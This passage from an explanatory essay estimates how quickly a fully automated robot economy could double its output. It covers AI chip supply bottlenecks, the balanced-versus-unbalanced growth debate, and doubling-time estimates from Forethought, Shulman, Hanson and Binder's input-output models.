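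**Logic wafers.** Phones and PCs use most of the advanced logic wafers, so at first AI companies could get more by outbidding other buyers. They had 11% of the supply, so they could expand about ninefold, or roughly three doublings, if everyone else gave up their share. But the most advanced wafers were scarce much sooner, by April 2026, as were the equipment, substrates and materials for packaging, according to TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026). Phone makers had not stopped buying, and the newest AI chips need the newest production lines, which are only part of the total supply. Estimates of room to expand that are based on the entire world supply can therefore be much too high.

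**Power.** By late 2025 AI data centers had a total power capacity of tens of gigawatts, which Epoch AI compares with New York State's peak demand of about 31 gigawatts. Chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, but if computing capacity grows 2.6-fold in a year, electricity use still has to grow about 1.9-fold. Gas turbine deliveries are booked into the next decade, so electricity could become the next input to limit growth, though it has not yet stopped total computing capacity from more than doubling each year.

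Money may also run short. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 estimate that five large cloud companies' capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

### Growth continued, but at the pace of the bottleneck

AI computing kept expanding despite the shortages. The computing power that chipmakers add each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Some evidence suggests a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between two generations of chips. During this time, memory replaced packaging as the main limit, and flash memory went from a shortage to a forecast surplus.

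The shortages probably kept growth below what buyers wanted. Leaders of most major AI companies have said they want more chips than they can get. The drop from sixfold to 2.5-fold growth is weaker evidence, because 2023 was an unusual year. Companies were buying Nvidia's new H100 chip in large numbers after the release of ChatGPT, and they had few AI chips to begin with.

For a robot economy, both cases suggest that producers can increase output of most manufactured parts that become scarce, often within one to three years, if someone is willing to pay. They also suggest that the number of scarce inputs grows quickly. Total AI computing power has doubled six or seven times since the end of 2022, while shortages have spread from packaging to ordinary memory, advanced wafers and the equipment that makes them. Buyers had to worry about only a few inputs at a time, but after several doublings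 much of the chip industry was trying to expand at once.

### An older argument about balanced growth

Development economists had a similar dispute. In 1943 Paul Rosenstein-Rodan argued that poor countries should build many industries together. He thought a lone shoe factory would fail because its workers would spend only a little of their pay on shoes. If many kinds of factories opened at the same time, their workers could buy each other's products. Ragnar Nurkse developed this into a case for balanced growth in the 1950s.

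Albert Hirschman replied in 1958 that a country able to build everything at once would not be poor. He advised governments to concentrate on a few industries that had many suppliers and customers. Investors could then tell from the resulting shortages and surpluses what to build next. A new steelworks, for example, would create demand for coal and machinery and make it easier to start a shipyard.

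The two sides were mostly arguing about markets and people's ability to make investment decisions. A robot economy would buy most of its own output, so Rosenstein-Rodan's worry about finding enough customers hardly applies to it. Hirschman's idea that shortages guide investment fits both the war and the AI boom well, but it describes the order in which industries expand and doesn't imply that suppliers can stay small forever.

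South Korea is often cited as a success for unbalanced growth. Its exports rose from about $100 million in 1964 to $10 billion in 1977, doubling about every two years in current dollars. In 1973 the government set out to build up steel, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics, chemicals and nonferrous metals, well before the country had the suppliers or customers these industries needed. Some of the new plants, especially those for heavy machinery, stood partly idle by 1980, but steel and shipbuilding became major exporters.

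Korea could do this because it imported what it didn't make. The large steelworks that opened at Pohang in 1973 used Japanese equipment and foreign ore and coal, and Korean factories bought oil, machine tools and many of their parts abroad. The industries Korea lacked already existed in other countries, and its purchases were too small to cause a shortage there.

A robot economy in a single country could follow the same strategy for its first few doublings. Once it was as large as the rest of the world's industry, other producers would be unable to supply it in such quantities.

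### Booms within a slower economy

The wartime and AI booms relied on outside supply in the same way. American munitions makers took steel, workers and machine tools from civilian uses. The four leading AI chip designers spent about $52 billion on components for those chips in 2025, less than a thousandth of world output. Even in its fastest decades, Korea's whole economy grew by around 9% a year and took about eight years to double.

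None of these cases involved mines, steelworks, power plants and machine tool makers all doubling every year. The bearing makers' growth shows that one supplier can quadruple its output within five years when it can buy steel from a much larger industry, but not whether the steel industry could have quadrupled too while its own suppliers were trying to do the same. The input-output calculations are still the best guide to growth across all these industries at once, even though they assume that every industry can expand.

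In some ways a robot economy would have it easier than these industries did. Foundries and bearing plants ran short of workers in 1944, and the Board concluded that a 48-hour week was usually best, since longer hours brought more illness and accidents. Robots would remove both limits. Modern computers could also easily process reports from 10,000 contractors. But they might not solve another of the Board's problems: procurement officers exaggerated what they needed and how soon they needed it. Some shipyards were holding steel they couldn't use for 18 months while the Navy urgently needed escort ships.

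## How much do estimated doubling times depend on the answer?

Published estimates of a robot economy's first doubling time range from a few months to almost seven years, even though most assume full automation and roughly today's machines. Much of the spread arises because some estimates measure how quickly robots could pay for more robots, while others include the power plants, mines and steelworks those robots would need.

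### Estimates that start from a factory or a robot

Forethought used two methods. The first compares what factories produce each year with what they are worth. A $1 billion factory that adds $1 billion of value a year could pay for a second factory in a year. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so they would need about two years. (Forethought wrote billions for both figures, evidently a slip.)

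The two-year figure is strictly a payback time. If new factories began work immediately, manufacturing would grow at 2.6/5.4 = 0.48 a year and double in 1.4 years. Forethought starts from two years and adjusts downward, because it expects the gain from running factories day and night to outweigh the cost of labor, and AI management to cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. That brings its estimate to about a year or less.

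Value added is what manufacturers have left after paying for electricity, ore and other supplies, so the $5.4 trillion excludes the power plants and mines that produce them. This method counts the factories but assumes that their suppliers outside manufacturing can keep up.

The second method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its purchase price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and was twice as productive per hour could do the work of six such workers, worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

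The five-month estimate leaves out most of the cost of building new factories, because a robot's price in effect covers only the rent on existing factories. Forethought corrects for this by multiplying the capital part of the price by the normal payoff period divided by the doubling time.

Suppose, for example, that $20,000 of the $100,000 price pays for buildings and machines throughout the supply chain, and that their owners normally recover the cost over ten years. If robots double every *T* years, the $20,000 becomes 20,000 × 10/*T*. In thousands of dollars, a robot earns its full cost when

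240*T* = 80 + 200/*T*,

which gives *T* = 1.1 years. If capital made up only a tenth of the price, the answer would be about ten months, and if it made up the whole price, two years. Counting new factories therefore lengthens the doubling time by a factor of two to five.

Forethought also points out that doubling in five months would require new factories to open within weeks, whereas they now take one or two years. It settles on one to two years, then halves this because AI would replace the expensive human thinking in today's production costs. The result is again about a year or less, though it trusts this method less than the first. The note's main text gives an initial doubling time of about a year, but its appendix ends with "a few years" without explaining the difference.

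Both methods ignore limits on natural resources. One reader of Forethought's note objected that it left out Amdahl's law and the factors of production. A participant in another discussion of the note argued that raw materials have never held back growth before, and that faster growth would bring more labor and capital for extracting them. This is a good argument about iron ore, which more machines can dig up, but a much weaker one about an input whose supply grows slowly however many machines its producers have.

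### Shulman's estimates

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher whose work has influenced many forecasts of this kind, described a similar process in a June 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. In his account, the first robots come from converted car plants, much as in Todd's proposal. People who have lost office jobs to AI do the manual work, following instructions from an AI through a phone and headset. The system doesn't have to build whole new factories until after this stage.

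Forethought estimates that such directed human labor could raise physical output about tenfold before robots took over. Better guidance might double the average worker's output, better management might triple the average firm's, and moving office workers to manual jobs might double output again. But output can't rise tenfold unless steel and electricity rise nearly as much, and better-directed workers can't get ten times as much power out of a power plant that already runs day and night. A tenfold gain is therefore more believable for a few products than for industry as a whole.

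For the next stage, Shulman told Patel that doubling the entire industrial system in a year would raise capital costs about tenfold, for the same reason Forethought gives. Shulman expects mass production, better designs and AI supervision to offset this increase. The number of robots would then double in less than a year at first, and later within months. The estimate includes new factories, but it depends on a large cost reduction that Shulman judged plausible but did not calculate in detail.

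Shulman gave more numbers a year later in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. An AI chip that cost $30,000 and did work worth $100 an hour would pay for itself in 300 hours. Industrial robots that cost $50,000 to $100,000 and replaced several workers each would pay for themselves in well under a year. In sunny deserts, the best solar panels take about two-thirds of a year to produce as much energy as was used to make them.

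Shulman acknowledges that all three payback times would be longer if production had to expand quickly. TSMC, for instance, had about $70 billion in revenue in 2022 and plants and equipment worth about $100 billion. To recover the whole $100 billion in one year on top of its usual revenue, it would have to charge about 2.4 times its current prices. If the price of the finished chip rose by the same factor, the chip would still pay for itself in a month. But TSMC's equipment makers and their suppliers would also have to build new plants.

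A more serious problem is that the chip and robot figures use today's wages. Shulman told Patel that financial and physical returns would diverge. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could earn back its price in six weeks at current wages, yet finds that the economy that makes such robots would take about a year to double. As robots became common, the market value of their work would fall, but building each one would still take the same amount of steel.

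### Estimates for the whole economy

Economy-wide models avoid this problem because they include all capital. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, Binder lists a 2001 estimate by the economist Robin Hanson among those in line with a one-year doubling. Such models usually treat all machines and buildings as one kind of capital. They therefore assume that every input scales with the rest, and can't show what would happen if one input didn't.

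Binder's own calculation in Part 1 treats 398 industries separately and gives a doubling time of 1.2 years, after allowing for construction lags and depletion. If people consume part of the output, at a rate taken from a standard economic model of saving, growth falls from 0.59 to 0.32 a year and the doubling time rises to 2.2 years. In the August 2026 essay, Binder gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output.

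These rates apply once the economy has the right mix of industries. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder starts from today's mix instead, and the first doubling takes 2.4 to 4.3 years even before allowing for construction lags.

| Estimate | What doubles | Doubling time | Capacity it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, value of factories | Manufacturing capital | A year or less | Factories, but not power plants or mines |
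| Forethought, robot earnings | Robots | About a year or less | New factories, through a rough multiplier |
| Shulman, interview with Patel | Robots and their factories | Under a year, later months | New factories, through a rough multiplier |
| Shulman, interview with 80,000 Hours | The whole economy | Well under a year | Chips, robots and solar power, each on its own |
| Hanson | The whole economy | About a year | All capital, treated as one kind |
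| Binder, Part 1 | Output of the fastest-growing mix | 1.2 years, or 2.2 with consumption | 398 industries |
| Binder, Part 2 | US energy output | 2.4 to 4.3 years, then faster | 71 sectors, starting from today's capacity |

Most of the estimates are close to a year, but they are weaker support for a one-year doubling time than they appear to be, because Forethought and Shulman assume that AI makes production much cheaper or more efficient, while Binder assumes 2017 methods. Without the gains from AI management, Forethought's first method would give about two years.

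### Starting from today's industries

Binder first considers a simple case in which the existing economy invests in a separate robot sector. Let *K* be the robot sector's capital, *g* its growth rate when it reinvests everything, and *I* the amount that the old economy adds each year. The sector's capital then grows by *gK* + *I* a year. If it starts from nothing, after *t* years it is

*K* = (*I*/*g*)(e^(*gt*) − 1).

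If the old economy invests 13% of GDP, about what Americans now spend on buildings and equipment, total output doubles in about five years. If it invests only 0.1%, doubling takes about twelve years. Cutting the investment 130-fold adds only about seven years because the robot sector soon gets most of its investment from its own output.

This simple case treats all capital as interchangeable, so Binder then divides the economy into 71 sectors and tracks the capital in each. At every moment a planner chooses how much of each sector's capacity to use and where to build more. No sector can produce more than its capital allows. New construction can use only what remains of each good after production, repairs and consumption. People keep consuming what they consume now, net trade stays constant, and everything else goes into growth.

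The economy has no single doubling time during this transition, because its sectors grow at different rates. Binder uses the output of utilities, mainly electricity, as the best single measure because everything else needs energy and utilities expand more slowly than any other sector that matters for growth.

| Scenario | Maximum growth rate (per year) | Years until energy output is 2× | 4× | 8× |
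|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor, current hours | 0.57 | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Robots and computing at their estimated cost, current hours | 0.53 | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Same costs, emergency hours | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

At current hours, with robots and computing at their estimated cost, the first doubling takes 4.3 years, the second 1.9 and the third 1.5. The third is close to the long-run doubling time of 1.3 years. By then the economy makes far more machinery and metal than today, and nearly has the mix of industries that grows fastest.

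Running plants longer cuts the first doubling time from 4.3 years to 2.4. Tearing down capital that the new economy doesn't need helps very little. The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, much of it in housing, shops and hospitals. Binder let the planner demolish any of this and reuse the components. Even with the unrealistic assumption that every component kept its full value, energy output doubled only a few months sooner.

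Most existing capital still makes things people use, so the planner can't take it without lowering living standards. Much of the rest is of little use to a factory builder. Letting consumers postpone buying durable goods, such as cars, also made almost no difference. This is consistent with the case for converting car plants, because a surplus that could multiply robot production many times over may still be small compared with all the country's power plants.

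### Construction lags and saving

The results so far assume that new capital starts producing immediately. Binder thinks lags of six months for buildings and about five weeks for equipment are plausible, which gives an average of roughly four to six months. At emergency hours, this lag lengthens the first doubling of energy output from 2.4 years to about four.

The next table combines lags with limits on the share of output the economy invests. In each cell, the first number is the time the first doubling takes, and the second is the additional time for the second doubling. All results assume emergency hours, and consumption never falls below today's level.

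| Largest share of output invested | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4 + 1.4 years | 4.1 + 1.9 years | 5.6 + 2.2 years |
| 50% | 2.6 + 1.9 years | 4.3 + 2.3 years | 5.8 + 2.6 years |
| 30% | 3.8 + 2.8 years | 5.3 + 3.2 years | 6.7 + over 3.3 years |

A half-year lag adds 1.7 years to the first doubling, more than three times its own length, probably because expansion happens in stages and each stage has to wait for the one before it. For example, machine makers have to build new plants before they can equip more steelworks, and power plants need output from both.

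Investing more than about 70% of output doesn't make the economy grow faster, because the machinery, metal and construction industries are too small at first to turn the extra investment into new capacity. Even if people consumed 80% of output, energy output would double in under six years, assuming no lags.

Binder also let consumption rise by a fixed percentage each year after a one-year delay. The delay is needed because several sectors now sell everything they can spare to consumers, and these sectors must expand before consumption of all goods can grow.

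Binder thinks the first doubling would most plausibly take four to five years. The real transition could take longer if investors hesitated or if robot crews needed time to learn construction. It could be shorter because the economy would probably make more machinery and use more automation by the time full automation arrived. With only 71 sectors, the model is even more likely than Part 1 to miss a shortage of a single part.

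### Why robots multiply before power plants do

The number of robots can grow rapidly while energy output barely increases, mainly because there are so few robots to begin with. Going from 20,000 robots to 20 million takes ten doublings. At $30,000 each, 20 million robots would cost $600 billion, about 1% of the value of America's existing buildings and equipment. Binder estimates that a working robot draws about a kilowatt, so 20 million of them would need 20 gigawatts, less than New York State's peak demand.

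With emergency hours and no construction lags, the robot population in the 71-sector model passes 20 million after about four years and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. Energy output doubles only twice in the first four years. The robot population's doubling time eventually settles at roughly a year, close to that of the rest of the economy. Binder notes that the early numbers are broadly comparable to the ranges Denain and Rivière derived from component supplies.

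Machinery and primary metals also double within months. Both industries are now small enough that the planner can double them with a modest amount of construction and equipment from elsewhere. Doubling electricity, by contrast, takes as much new generating capacity as the country has built over many decades, and the industries that would build that capacity start out small.

Prices would reflect this imbalance. Binder expects physical goods to become more expensive at first, as investors bid for machinery and construction workers, and more people to work in factories while the boom lasts. Early in the transition, robot sales would grow explosively, while electricity output would grow only as it does in a strong but ordinary investment boom.

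### An illustration over ten years

The following four cases illustrate, rather than forecast, how many times yearly robot production could double in ten years. While spare supply lasts, production doubles every six months, as humanoid production has recently. When every input has to scale, it doubles every 1.2 years, as in Part 1. In the last case, one input can't be replaced and its supply grows by only 20% a year.

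| Case | Doublings in ten years | Production, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| Spare supply never runs out | 20 | about 1,000,000× |
| Everything scales from the start | 8.3 | about 320× |
| Five doublings on spare supply, then everything scales | 11.3 | about 2,400× |
| Five doublings on spare supply, then one input grows 20% a year | 7.0 | about 130× |

Starting from the 16,000 humanoids made in 2025, annual production grows to nearly 17 billion in the first case, about 39 million in the third and about 2 million in the fourth. A year's output in the first case would weigh ten times as much as all the cars the world now makes in a year, so spare supply would have run out before production reached that level.

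The third case uses up its spare supply in two and a half years. An economy that scaled everything from the start would double about twice in that time, and the spare supply gives the third case 2.9 more doublings than that. The lead doesn't grow after that, so the third case is still 2.9 doublings ahead of the second after twenty years.

The gap caused by the slow input keeps growing. After ten years the fourth case is 4.3 doublings behind the third and makes about a twentieth as many robots. After twenty years it is ten doublings behind and makes a thousandth as many. The fourth case starts much faster than the economy that scaled everything from the start, but falls behind it after about seven and a half years.

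The size of the spare supply is uncertain, so it makes sense to vary it. Robot makers may be unable to buy more than a fraction of the world's gears, or they may find substitutes and expand production more than expected.

| Doublings on spare supply | Total in ten years if everything then scales | Total if one input then grows 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 11.3 | 7.0 |
| 8 | 13.0 | 9.6 |

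Raising spare supply from two doublings to eight makes it 64 times as large relative to current use. This adds 3.5 doublings of growth over ten years if everything can scale afterward, and 5.2 if one input can't. Even with eight doublings of spare supply, the slow input reduces growth by 3.4 doublings by the tenth year. To make up for that within ten years, robot makers would need about 1,000 times their initial use of the input, instead of 32 times.

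The illustration probably overstates growth in the two cases where everything scales, because it ignores the slow start described in Part 2. With half of output invested and a half-year lag, energy output doubles twice in the first 6.6 years. If it then doubled every 20 months, it would reach about 16 times its starting level after ten years, which is four doublings instead of 8.3. Planners could shorten the delay by starting to build power plants and machine tool factories while robot makers were still using up spare supply.

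On the other hand, a doubling time of 1.2 years may be too long for an economy that has redesigned its factories for robots. Binder expects such an economy to grow considerably faster than one that keeps 2017 production methods. If it doubled every six months while scaling everything, it would double 20 times in ten years, as many times as an economy whose spare supply never ran out. An economy that must expand every input can therefore still grow quickly if the whole set of industries can reproduce itself quickly and every one of them can keep up.

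Experience could also speed up production. Forethought looks at how costs have fallen in other industries and expects the number of robots to double one to five times before their growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, an economy with an initial doubling time of 1.2 years would complete nine doublings in 6.3 years instead of 10.8. This pattern can't continue for long, because growth would become infinitely fast after 7.2 years. Forethought adds that if one kind of capital gets cheaper more slowly than robots and has no good substitute, it could hold back all the others.
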